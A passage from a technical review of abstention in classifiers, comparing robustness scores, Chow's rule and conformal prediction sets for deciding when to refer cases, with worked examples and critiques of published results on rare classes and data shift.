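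In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock published another comparison that fixes one of these weaknesses. They used 11 of the datasets, repeated the procedure ten times on each and averaged the curves. They also added the local measures based on total variation and chi-squared divergence. With naive Bayes, the average areas of all nine scores were between about 0.877 and 0.884. The chi-squared measure was highest at 0.884, followed by total uncertainty at 0.882 and contamination at 0.881. With forests, the three robustness measures scored about 0.88, epistemic uncertainty 0.877 and total uncertainty 0.871. The top probability scored only about 0.842. They did not name a best measure, because the order changed with the classifier and the share rejected.

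They also reported the selective accuracy at four rejection rates. These figures are for forests, in percent.

| Share rejected | Local robustness (total variation) | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.96 | 84.06 | 83.68 | 83.81 |
| 25% | 86.54 | 86.54 | 85.68 | 85.25 |
| 75% | 89.77 | 88.72 | 89.87 | 84.21 |
| 90% | 90.52 | 87.82 | 91.73 | 81.44 |

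For a hospital that refers a tenth of its cases, the difference between the scores would hardly matter. At higher rejection rates, the forest's top probability becomes a very poor guide, and its most confident tenth of predictions is less accurate than the 90% it keeps at the lowest rate. This is possibly because each leaf of a tree takes its class probabilities directly from the training cases that reach it. If three cases reach a leaf and all are benign, that leaf gives "benign" a probability of 1. Robustness therefore has a large advantage over the top probability because the forest's probabilities are so bad, and a score based on retrained forests corrects much of the same problem.

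Robustness has a practical advantage over total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because it needs only the classifier that the hospital already has. The uncertainty scores require ten more training runs, which may be expensive, or impossible if the hospital bought the classifier without its training data.

For all of these experiments, Detavernier and De Bock removed every continuous feature and every case with missing values, leaving only discrete features. This probably makes the classifiers less accurate than those a bank or hospital would build from the same records. The experiments also don't show how the scores compare on continuous measurements such as blood pressure or income.

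### Extending robustness to discriminative classifiers

The measures above work only for generative classifiers. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, also from March 2026, develops a ratio-based measure that needs only the two largest class probabilities. De Bock described this kind of measure in his 2025 talk.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Changing the model multiplies the probability of each outcome by some factor, and the measure takes the size of the change to be the largest factor divided by the smallest. For the runner-up to draw level, its factor has to be p₁/p₂ times that of the top class. No smaller change can overturn the prediction, and a change of exactly this size can produce a tie. The paper converts the ratio to a scale from 0 to 1:

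r = 1 − p₂/p₁ = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁.

If p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, then r = 0.5, and the prediction stays the same when the class probabilities are multiplied by different factors, as long as the largest factor is less than twice the smallest. With two classes, r = 2 − 1/p₁, which ranks predictions the same way as the top probability, so r can't improve on that probability for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

With more classes, the order can differ from those of both the top probability and the margin.

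| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second probability | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Robustness r | 0.50 | 0.83 |

B's remaining probability is spread over 14 classes with 0.05 each. No other class is nearly as probable as the top one, so r is high, but the classifier's own estimate gives the prediction a 70% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule would refer B before A. The measure identifies predictions that a change to the model is unlikely to overturn, and with many classes these are not necessarily the ones most likely to be right.

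Unlike global contamination robustness, the measure does not give lower scores to unusual inputs. The paper warns that the measure may favour overconfident predictions and recommends calibrating the classifier first.

The experiments used 15 datasets of 569 to 45,312 cases, most with continuous features, and 15 random splits of each. For gradient boosting, XGBoost, random forests and generative forests, accuracy rose as the test rejected the predictions with the lowest r. (Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and XGBoost is a widely used version of it.) On one dataset, the random forest was initially less accurate than the two boosting methods but overtook them once the test had rejected about 20% of cases. A hospital that plans to refer a fifth of its patients should therefore compare classifiers by their accuracy at that rejection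 rate rather than on all patients.

The only other abstention score in these experiments was the local contamination robustness of generative forests. The new measure gave better curves in both examples shown, and the paper reports similar behaviour on the other datasets. With two classes, the new measure is equivalent to the top probability, so this result is hard to reconcile with the March results for forests, where local robustness beat the top probability on 12 of 14 datasets. The paper does not settle the reason but suggests that the earlier restriction to discrete features may matter. Larger training sets could also have given the forests better probabilities.

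### Choosing between classifiers

*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* also uses r to decide which of two classifiers should handle a case. It takes the two classifiers that are most accurate on a validation set (labelled cases kept out of training) and computes r for each one's prediction. The first classifier makes the prediction unless the second's r divided by the first's exceeds a threshold t, in which case the second does.

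The direct strategy, RS-D, picks the t that gives the highest overall accuracy on the validation set. The indirect strategy, RS-I, uses only the cases above each possible t and picks the value where the second classifier's accuracy most exceeds the first's. The paper compared both with four existing selection methods based on the classifiers' accuracy on similar validation cases, and with always using the classifier that did best in validation.

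| Wrong labels in training and validation data | RS-D beats the single best classifier | RS-I beats it | Best existing method beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 15 datasets | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 20% | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The robustness strategies hold up better when some labels are wrong, but the differences in accuracy are small. With clean labels, RS-I gains at most 0.17 percentage points over the single best classifier. RS-D gains up to 0.46 points but loses 1.43 on a dataset of spoken vowels, and averaged over the 15 datasets it is no more accurate than the single best classifier. RS-D's largest gain, about one point, comes on electricity price data with 20% of the labels wrong. The paper suggests that uncertainty scores could be used instead but does not test them, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on robustness.

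## Abstaining when a conformal prediction set does not hold exactly one label

Robustness scores rank predictions but don't give the error rate among those the hospital accepts. With conformal prediction, the hospital first chooses α, the share of cases in which it can tolerate missing the true label. The method then returns a set of labels for each image, and on average these sets miss the true label in at most a share α of cases. The hospital can accept the images whose set holds exactly one label and refer the rest.

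### Building the sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to its true label.
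3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label and return all labels that score at most q.

Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration images with these scores:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

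At α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q = 0.70, and the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A new image with probabilities of 0.85 for "malignant" and 0.15 for "benign" gets the set {malignant}. An image with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels.

Position 18 may look too high, since 90% of 19 is only 17.1. The difference allows for the new image, whose true label also has a score. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. With probability 18/20 it takes one of the first 18, and then it is no larger than q and the set contains the true label. In general, if no two scores are equal,

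1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 calibration cases, the hospital can't usefully set α below 0.05. The threshold would be the 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the method would return every label for every image.

### What the guarantee assumes and leaves open

The argument about places needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. This is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For example, 20 images drawn at random without replacement from one archive are exchangeable but not independent. If the new images come from a different scanner, exchangeability may fail.

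Coverage holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier gives low probabilities to many true labels, which raises q and enlarges the sets. The sets can therefore have the required coverage and still be too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

The guarantee applies to average coverage across patients. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets achieve the promised 90% coverage by always containing the right answer for a group that makes up 90% of people and never containing it for the other 10%. The guarantee is useless to that second group. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

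The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a hospital's long-run coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution and has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

### Accepting only single-label sets

With two classes, a prediction set can hold zero, one or two labels. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) accept a prediction only if its set holds exactly one label, and abstain otherwise. They call it ambiguity rejection when the set holds both labels, because either class is plausible, and novelty rejection when the set is empty, because neither class fits. Some earlier methods tried to avoid empty sets, but *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) also treats them as a useful output.

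The error rate among accepted predictions is generally not α. A set with both labels can't miss the true one, and an empty set always does. If the sets miss at a rate of exactly α, and σ is the error rate among single-label sets, then

α = P(empty) × 1 + P(single) × σ + P(both) × 0,

and therefore

σ = (α − P(empty)) / P(single).

With 1,000 images and α = 0.05, the prediction sets miss the true label 50 times on average. If 10 sets are empty and 800 hold one label, the empty sets account for 10 misses and the single-label sets for the other 40, so σ = 40/800 = 5%. If no set is empty and 800 hold one label, all 50 misses are among the accepted predictions, so σ = 50/800 = 6.25%. Without empty sets, σ is α divided by the acceptance rate, so it exceeds α whenever the hospital refers anyone.

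### The same ranking as the top probability

For two classes and the score "one minus predicted probability", the single-label rule is a threshold on the top probability. Let p be the top probability, so that p is at least 0.5 and the other class has 1 − p. The top label scores 1 − p and the other label scores p. The set therefore contains the top label if p ≥ 1 − q and the other label if p ≤ q. There are two cases:

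- If q is at least 0.5, the top label is in every set that contains the other one. The set holds one label when p > q and both when p ≤ q.
- If q is below 0.5, p is always larger than q, so the other label never enters. The set holds one label when p ≥ 1 − q and none when p < 1 − q.

In both cases the hospital accepts the images whose top probability passes the larger of q and 1 − q. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold, but the order in which the rule would reject images is the order of their top probabilities. At any given acceptance rate, the selective accuracy is the same as for Chow's rule with the same classifier, apart from ties. The 19 calibration scores give these thresholds:

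| α | q | Top probability needed for a single label | Set for the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | above 0.90 | both labels |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | above 0.70 | both labels |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | above 0.55 | both labels |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | at least 0.55 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | at least 0.62 | none |

As α rises, the rule first accepts more images and then fewer. A calibration score above 0.5 means the classifier predicted the wrong class, so the turning point lies near the classifier's error rate, which is 3/19 or about 16% here. Above that rate, the classifier's errors account for only some of the misses that α permits, and the rest come from empty sets. A hospital that raises α from 0.15 to 0.25 hoping to refer fewer patients will therefore refer more.

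With this score, the threshold also gives empty sets to the most ambiguous images, those with probabilities closest to 0.5, so an empty set is weak evidence that an image is novel. A strange image gets a single label if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99. An empty set is better evidence of novelty when the score is, for example, the distance to the nearest training example of a class, because an input far from both classes then scores badly for both labels.

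In *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) used this score with random forests on ten two-class datasets, and their figures show how far σ can be from α. On German Credit, the forest was wrong on about a third of all cases, so no sets should be empty at the levels below. The average set size then gives the share of single-label sets, and dividing the observed miss rate by that share gives the error rate among them.

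| α | Observed misses | Average labels per set | Single-label sets | Implied error among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.909 | 9.1% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 1.728 | 27.2% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 10.2% | 1.562 | 43.8% | 23% |

A bank that set α to 0.1 and accepted the single-label sets would be wrong on almost a quarter of the applicants it decided automatically, although the sets have the guaranteed 90% coverage. By contrast, on a dataset of chess endgames where the forest is 98.5% accurate, only about 0.2% of the accepted predictions are wrong at the same α. About 9.9% of the sets are empty, and these account for nearly all of the 10.1% of sets that miss the true label.

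*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the ranking. It attributes the higher accuracy of single-label sets to the network's uncertainty measure, not to the conformal procedure, which can't guarantee any particular accuracy for them. It recommends methods that set a threshold for selective accuracy directly, such as the labelled-data bounds of Geifman and El-Yaniv. This fits the formula for σ, which gives the error rate only after the hospital knows how many sets are empty and how many hold one label.

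### Several classes, other scores and separate thresholds

With more than two classes, the top probability alone no longer determines whether the rule abstains. At q = 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. The rule accepts an image with probabilities of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, because only one label enters the set, but rejects an image with 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, because two do. It therefore accepts the image whose top label has the lower probability. If q is below 0.5, however, a label needs a probability above 0.5, which at most one label can have, so the rule is again a threshold on the top probability.

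The score determines what the rule compares with its threshold. A margin score subtracts the label's probability from the highest probability among the other labels. The adaptive score described by Angelopoulos and Bates adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label being scored, and their version of the prediction set always contains at least one label. Ignoring ties, these definitions give the following conditions.

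| Score | Condition for a single-label set with several classes |
|---|---|
| One minus probability | Top probability at least 1 − q, second probability below 1 − q |
| Margin | Lead of the top class over the second larger than q (or than −q if q is negative) |
| Adaptive | Top probability at least q |

With two classes, all three scores rank images by the top probability. With more than two, the margin score ranks them by the difference between the two highest probabilities, while the adaptive score still uses the top probability.

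*How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency* compared the first two scores using eight kinds of classifier on 11 real and five artificial datasets. In most cases, the margin gave more single-label sets, while one minus probability gave smaller sets on average. But on some datasets, only half of the single-label sets contained the true label. The study also proposes combining the scores by using one minus probability at level α, but switching to the margin's set at level α/2 when only the margin gives a single label. The combined set can miss the true label only if one of its two parts does, so its miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 1.5α. On the artificial data, the observed miss rates were close to or below α.

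*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs a score to produce more single-label sets while keeping the average set small. More single labels mean fewer referrals, but they don't ensure that the accepted predictions are more accurate. With several classes, a set of two labels can also miss the true one, so the formula for σ becomes an upper limit:

σ ≤ (α − P(empty)) / P(single).

Suppose α = 0.1, no set is empty, and 30% of the sets hold one label. Then up to a third of the accepted predictions could be wrong. The actual rate may be far lower, because misses can also fall on the larger sets. In the experiments of *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, single-label sets were right more often than the coverage level required.

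*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) separates the decision to accept an input from the size of its prediction set. It uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and a second to build sets for only those inputs. It then searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the smallest average set size while meeting limits on the acceptance rate and on the error among accepted inputs.

When each class has its own threshold, abstention no longer depends only on the top probability, even with two classes. Suppose a hospital calibrates a classifier this way and finds q = 0.3 for "benign" and q = 0.8 for "malignant". The prediction set then includes "benign" if its probability is at least 0.7, and "malignant" if its probability is at least 0.2. An image with a 0.25 probability of being malignant gets both labels, so the hospital refers it. An image with a 0.35 probability gets only "malignant",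 so the hospital accepts that label, even though the image's top probability is lower (0.65 rather than 0.75) and the classifier gives "benign" the higher probability.

### Estimating the error rate without new labels

The formula for σ has a practical advantage, because the hospital can count empty and single-label sets without knowing any diagnoses. If n new images produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimated error rate among the accepted predictions is

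(nα − e) / s.

The hospital can compute this estimate for many values of α, plot it against the share of images rejected, and choose a point on the curve. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but this is only approximately true because it divides by s, which is random. When α is large, the estimate is also noisy and can even be negative, because it subtracts a large number of empty sets from a similar number of expected misses and divides the difference by a small s.

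Linusson and others had proposed a related rule in 2018, and Johansson and colleagues later developed it. The user chooses how many errors, k, to tolerate in a batch of n cases, and the rule makes as many predictions as it can while keeping the expected number of errors at or below k. It uses each label's p-value, which is the fraction of scores at least as large as the label's own, counting both the calibration scores and the label's own score. A conformal set contains the labels with p-values above α. The predicted class is the one with the largest p-value, and its "confidence" is one minus the second-largest p-value.

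In the earlier example, the image with a probability of 0.15 for "benign" has a score of 0.85 for that label. Only one calibration score is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1 and the confidence in "malignant" is 0.9.

If a prediction with confidence of at least λ is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most 1 − λ. A p-value that low occurs in at most a fraction 1 − λ of the n cases on average, so predictions with that confidence contain at most n(1 − λ) errors on average. If 600 of 1,000 images reach a confidence of 0.98, the hospital can expect at most 20 errors among those 600, a rate of 3.3%. The limit applies to errors in the whole batch, so a confidence of 0.98 doesn't mean that an individual prediction has a 2% chance of being wrong.

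Johansson and colleagues tested how well this predicts selective accuracy. They compared it with a classifier's raw probabilities and with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to correct those probabilities using labelled data. They split each of ten datasets at random 100 times and rejected test cases at nine rates from 10% to 90%. The table shows averages over the datasets, and the first two columns of figures are also averaged over the rejection rates.

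| Method | Gap between estimated and actual accuracy, decision trees | The same gap, random forests | Random forests' actual accuracy at 50% rejection | At 90% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 10.6 points | 4.6 points | 91.8% | 96.0% |
| Platt scaling | 1.1 | 1.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Conformal confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91.2% | 95.3% |

On German Credit at 50% rejection, the raw forest probabilities implied an accuracy of 86.3%, but the actual accuracy was 75.3%. The conformal method estimated 75.3% and achieved 75.2%. It therefore gives the bank a much more accurate estimate of its error rate but does not reduce errors. This lack of improvement is expected from the threshold result, because confidence and top probability give the same ranking when there are two classes. The slightly lower accuracy probably comes from holding back a third of the training data for calibration.

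The gaps of 0.3 points are between estimates and accuracies that Johansson and colleagues had averaged over 100 splits, so a bank with one calibration set and one batch of applicants should expect a larger gap.

They also estimated precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, by calibrating only on cases the model labels positive. For random forests, the average gap was 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for Platt scaling and 8.6 for raw probabilities. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extended the approach to more than two classes and also reported reliable error-rate estimates.

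### The correction for a fixed calibration set

The formula for σ is exact only if the sets miss the true label with probability exactly α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and is given the true label after every prediction. A hospital that received the true label so soon would have little need for the prediction. With split conformal prediction and one fixed calibration set, the long-run miss rate can be somewhat above or below α, and they criticise earlier studies for ignoring this.

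Their correction is to build the sets at a stricter level,

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of calibration cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is then at most α. For 500 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the stricter level is 0.052. This is more cautious than necessary, since the Beta distribution of coverage would allow a level of about 0.08.

The corresponding limit on the error rate among accepted predictions should be (α − P(empty)) / P(single). The published formula uses α′ instead of α, which appears to be a mistake, because the correction only ensures that the miss rate is below α. With no empty sets and 80% single-label sets, the limit in this example is 12.5%, while the published formula gives 6.5%. The lower figure is a fair estimate of the average error rate, but a hospital can't be 90% sure of staying below it.

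### Error-reject curves on three datasets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrated the rule on three two-class datasets, plotting the error rate among accepted predictions against the share rejected.

| Dataset | Cases | Method | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| qsar-biodeg (chemicals) | 1,055 | Full conformal prediction, which compares each new case with all the training cases | 100 training and 200 test cases, 100 repetitions |
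| spambase (emails) | 4,601 | Split conformal prediction with a random forest | 500 training, 500 calibration and 100 test cases, 1,000 repetitions |
| California housing | 20,640 | Split conformal prediction, retrained after each batch | 200 training cases at first and 100 more per batch, 300 calibration cases, ten batches |

For the chemicals, the score was the distance to the nearest example with the same label. At most about 40% of the sets held a single label at any α, so the rule had to reject at least about 60% of cases. With one minus the predicted probability as the score, the hospital could have accepted nearly all cases by setting α close to the classifier's error rate. This doesn't work with distances, because at any one α some cases may be close to both classes and others far from both.

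On the chemicals, two values of α sometimes gave the same rejection rate but different error rates, and the smaller α always gave the lower error rate. Under the threshold result, this can't happen with the probability score, because equal rejection rates mean that the rule accepts the same cases. On the emails, very low error rates required rejecting a share of cases that many users might find unacceptable.

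These experiments show which combinations of error rate and rejection rate a user can choose from. They don't compare the single-label rule with any other abstention rule, so they are no evidence that it makes fewer errors than a threshold on the top probability at the same rejection rate.

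## Conformal abstention with rare classes and shifted data

The conformal guarantee holds on average over patients from the same source as the calibration cases. It is weakest when the important cases are rare or when new patients differ from the calibration patients.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 skin lesions are malignant. At α = 0.05, the prediction sets may omit the true label for 50 lesions. If the sets for all 40 malignant lesions contain only "benign", and the sets for 10 benign lesions also omit the true label, overall coverage is 95% but coverage of the malignant class is zero. Each of those 40 sets contains a single label, so the hospital accepts the prediction and sends the patients with cancer home.

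### Why one threshold fails the rare class

A classifier trained on few malignant lesions often gives "malignant" a low probability even when that label is correct, so the true labels of malignant lesions have high nonconformity scores. But 96% of the calibration scores come from benign lesions, and most of these are close to zero, so the shared threshold q is low. At q = 0.3, "malignant" is included in the prediction set only if its probability is at least 0.7.

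Overall coverage is the average of the two classes' coverages, weighted by how common each class is. If overall coverage is exactly 1 − α, then

(1 − α) − rare-class coverage = (common share / rare share) × (common-class coverage − (1 − α)).

With three common cases for every rare one and overall coverage fixed, each extra point of common-class coverage lowers rare-class coverage by three points. Because common-class coverage can't exceed 100%, rare-class coverage has a lower limit. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the effect with random forests on four sets of molecules, using α = 0.1 and ten random splits. The table adds the lower limit that follows from the class proportions.

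| Dataset | Rare-class share | Lowest possible rare-class coverage | Measured, one threshold | Measured, one threshold per class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 23% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 SR-ARE (toxicity) | 16% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in trials) | 8% | 0% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

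On Tox21, coverage of the rare class is almost as low as the overall guarantee allows. Changing the classifier doesn't fix this. On BBBP, coverage of the rare class was 63.3% with a graph neural network and 72.4% with a pretrained chemical language model.

### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, groups the calibration cases by their true label and computes a threshold for each class from that class's scores alone. Each class then has coverage of at least 1 − α on average, if its new cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases.

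Using a separate threshold for each class largely moves the misses from one class to the other. BBBP has about 3,260 common molecules for every 1,000 rare ones. Among these, switching from one threshold to separate ones reduces the number of rare molecules whose prediction sets omit the true label from about 350 to 100, but raises the number of common ones from about 60 to 340. The total hardly changes, so separate thresholds help only if missing a rare case is worse than missing a common one.

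Separate thresholds also increase referrals, because many sets for common cases now include the rare label. On BBBP, the single-label rule accepts 95% of molecules with one threshold but at most 74% with separate thresholds, because the sets then average 1.26 labels. However, accuracy on the accepted rare molecules rises from 58.4% to 88.8%. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov calculate a large financial gain from this, but they count only the rare molecules and leave out the extra errors and referrals among the common ones.

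### The benchmark on 15 datasets

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, ran a broader test on 15 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. The datasets include card fraud, mammograms, loan defaults and failures of truck air-pressure systems. The rare class makes up 0.17% to 30% of cases, depending on the dataset. On each dataset, they tested seven kinds of classifier with three treatments of their probabilities (none, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function) and ten random splits, for 3,150 runs in all.

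The table gives averages at α = 0.1. The regularised score is a variant of the adaptive score that discourages large sets.

| Method | Rare-class coverage | Labels per set | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, one minus probability | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| One threshold, adaptive score | 55.6% | 1.09 | 19.8% |
| One threshold, regularised adaptive score | 48.7% | 1.07 | 15.7% |
| One threshold per class | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |

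Separate thresholds triple both the coverage of the rare class and the number of referrals. The difference is largest on the truck data, where 1.7% of cases are failures. With gradient boosting, coverage of failures rises from 0.8% to 89.8%.

Even then, an automatic verdict of "failure" may be wrong most of the time. Among 1,000 trucks, 17 have a failure and 983 don't. With 90% coverage in each class, the sets can leave out the correct label for about two of the failing trucks and 98 of the sound ones. If most of those 98 sets contain only "failure", false alarms will far outnumber the real failures the system identifies.

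Recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression raised the referral rate from 26.2% to 41.3% for random forests and a close relative, extremely randomised trees, and raised coverage of the rare class from 90.6% to 94.0%. (The paper's text describes a reduction in referrals, but its table shows this increase.) This is probably because isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives many cases the same probability, so a threshold that falls on a step adds a label to all their prediction sets at once.

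### Adding the cost of errors and referrals

Singh and colleagues set the cost of a missed rare case at 10 and of a false alarm at 1. Their rule acts on single-label sets and refers everything else, at a review cost that they vary. Referral is worthwhile if the review cost is below

(cost of errors without referral − cost of errors with referral) / share referred.

The baseline is a classifier that never abstains, with its threshold chosen to suit the two error costs. Its average cost is 0.340 per case, against 0.143 for separate thresholds. The second figure appears to leave out the cost of reviews, because referring 38.3% of cases at 0.5 each would already cost 0.19. If so, referral lowers the average cost only if a review costs less than (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or about 0.51. At a review cost of 0.5, separate thresholds would average 0.334 per case, almost the same as the baseline.

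A "cost-controlled" version refers 71.9% of cases, but the paper doesn't explain how it differs from the basic rule. If each review costs 0.5, the same calculation gives this version a cost of 0.381, higher than that of never abstaining. Elsewhere the paper gives costs of 0.313 for this version and 0.510 for the classifier that never abstains. These figures can't be reconciled with the table, so the claimed 38.6% saving is doubtful.

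The general form of Chow's rule is a simpler alternative. With these error costs and a review cost of 0.5, it predicts the common class if the probability p of the rare class is at most 0.05, predicts the rare class if p is at least 0.5, and refers the cases in between. Two-class conformal prediction with separate thresholds also refers the cases between two cut-offs on p, but it sets them from the required coverage without using the costs. Chow's rule sets its cut-offs from the costs and needs accurate probabilities. The benchmark's listed baselines don't include this form of Chow's rule, so the benchmark doesn't show which set of cut-offs gives the lower cost.

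### Molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds

A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the atoms that connect them, without the side chains. Drug companies often want predictions for molecules whose scaffolds do not appear in their training data. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested conformal prediction in this situation with gradient-boosted trees. One task was to predict a number, lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), so the prediction sets are intervals. The other was classification on BBBP.

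They put the larger scaffold groups in a pool for training, which left 1,260 lipophilicity molecules whose scaffolds occur only once in the data. They calibrated the same model twice, once on held-out molecules from the training pool and once on 428 of the molecules with new scaffolds. Both times, they tested it on the other 832 new-scaffold molecules. They repeated the whole procedure 18 times.

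With a 90% target, calibrating on familiar scaffolds gave 84.1% coverage on new ones, with an average interval width of 2.67. Calibrating on new scaffolds raised coverage to 90.4% and the average width to 3.08. The model is more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so calibrating on them makes the intervals too narrow for new ones.

Classification didn't suffer the same loss. On BBBP, coverage was 96.8% with familiar scaffolds and 95.2% with new ones. Part of the excess comes from a rule that replaces each empty set with the most probable label, but without that rule coverage was still 94.5% and 90.1%. Violating the assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily lower coverage. Rare-class coverage can still be low, however. When Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov split BBBP by scaffold differently and used one threshold, it averaged 61.3% and ranged from 38% to 80% across splits.

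### Which molecules the rule rejects

For lipophilicity, the model first predicts a lower and an upper limit, and the conformal step moves both outward by the same amount Q. (A negative Q moves them inward.) The width of each interval becomes

original width + 2Q.

If three molecules have original widths of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5 and Q is 0.3, their new widths are 1.6, 2.4 and 3.1. As with two-class classification, calibration leaves the order unchanged, so a company that abstains on the widest fifth of intervals rejects the same molecules before and after calibration.

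Srivastava and Kassetty then asked whether this order puts unfamiliar molecules first. They measured novelty by how little a molecule resembles its nearest training example, and local label variance by how much the labels of its ten most similar training molecules differ. A familiar molecule can still have high local label variance if near-identical molecules behave differently.

| Rank correlation | Lipophilicity | BBBP |
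|---|---|---|
| Abstention score and local label variance | 0.309 | 0.528 |
| Abstention score and novelty | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Abstention score and novelty, allowing for local variance | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Actual error and local label variance | 0.156 | 0.263 |
| Actual error and novelty | 0.220 | 0.041 |

The abstention score mostly reflects disagreement among similar training examples, so the rule performs ambiguity rejection more than novelty rejection. This is reasonable on BBBP, where errors also follow local variance. For lipophilicity, errors follow novelty more closely, and the score gives novelty too little weight. However, local variance and novelty are hard to separate, because a novel molecule's nearest neighbours aren't very similar to it and their labels tend to differ more.

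The BBBP result is weak evidence about conformal sets because most sets held one label. Srivastava and Kassetty broke ties by the disagreement among three retrained models, which determined almost the whole order of the cases. In classification too, the conformal step can't direct abstention towards novel inputs if the underlying score doesn't. Separate thresholds for each class can change which cases the rule rejects, but they depend on the label rather than on novelty.

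### Repairs for a known kind of shift

Each repair assumes that some part of the old distribution still holds.

| Repair | What must stay the same | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each class | The features of patients within each class | Enough labelled calibration cases of every class |
| Reweighting by class | The features of patients within each class | The new class proportions, or unlabelled new cases from which to estimate them |
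| Reweighting by features | The probability of each label given the features | How common each kind of patient is in the old and new data |
| Calibration on new cases | Nothing from the old data | Labelled cases from the new source |

Label shift is a change in class proportions alone. Separate thresholds for each class keep their coverage under label shift even when the new proportions are unknown, although the error rate among accepted predictions still changes. At α = 0.1, each class needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer, that class's label enters every prediction set.

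That limit is serious with thousands of classes, as in the plant and animal collections studied in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025). For each class, the paper sets a threshold between the one shared by all classes and the class's own, which makes prediction sets smaller but reduces coverage of rare species. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) instead groups classes with similar scores and gives each group one threshold.

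In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) pool the calibration cases but weight each one by its class's share of the new data divided by that class's share of the calibration data. If half the calibration scans are abnormal but 92% of the new ones are, an abnormal scan gets a weight of 1.84 and a normal one 0.16. The hospital can estimate the new shares without diagnoses, using how often its classifier flags the new scans. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of abnormal scans and 20% of normal ones. If it flags 76% of the new scans, about 80% of them are abnormal, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The coverage guarantee is exact only if the true shares are known.

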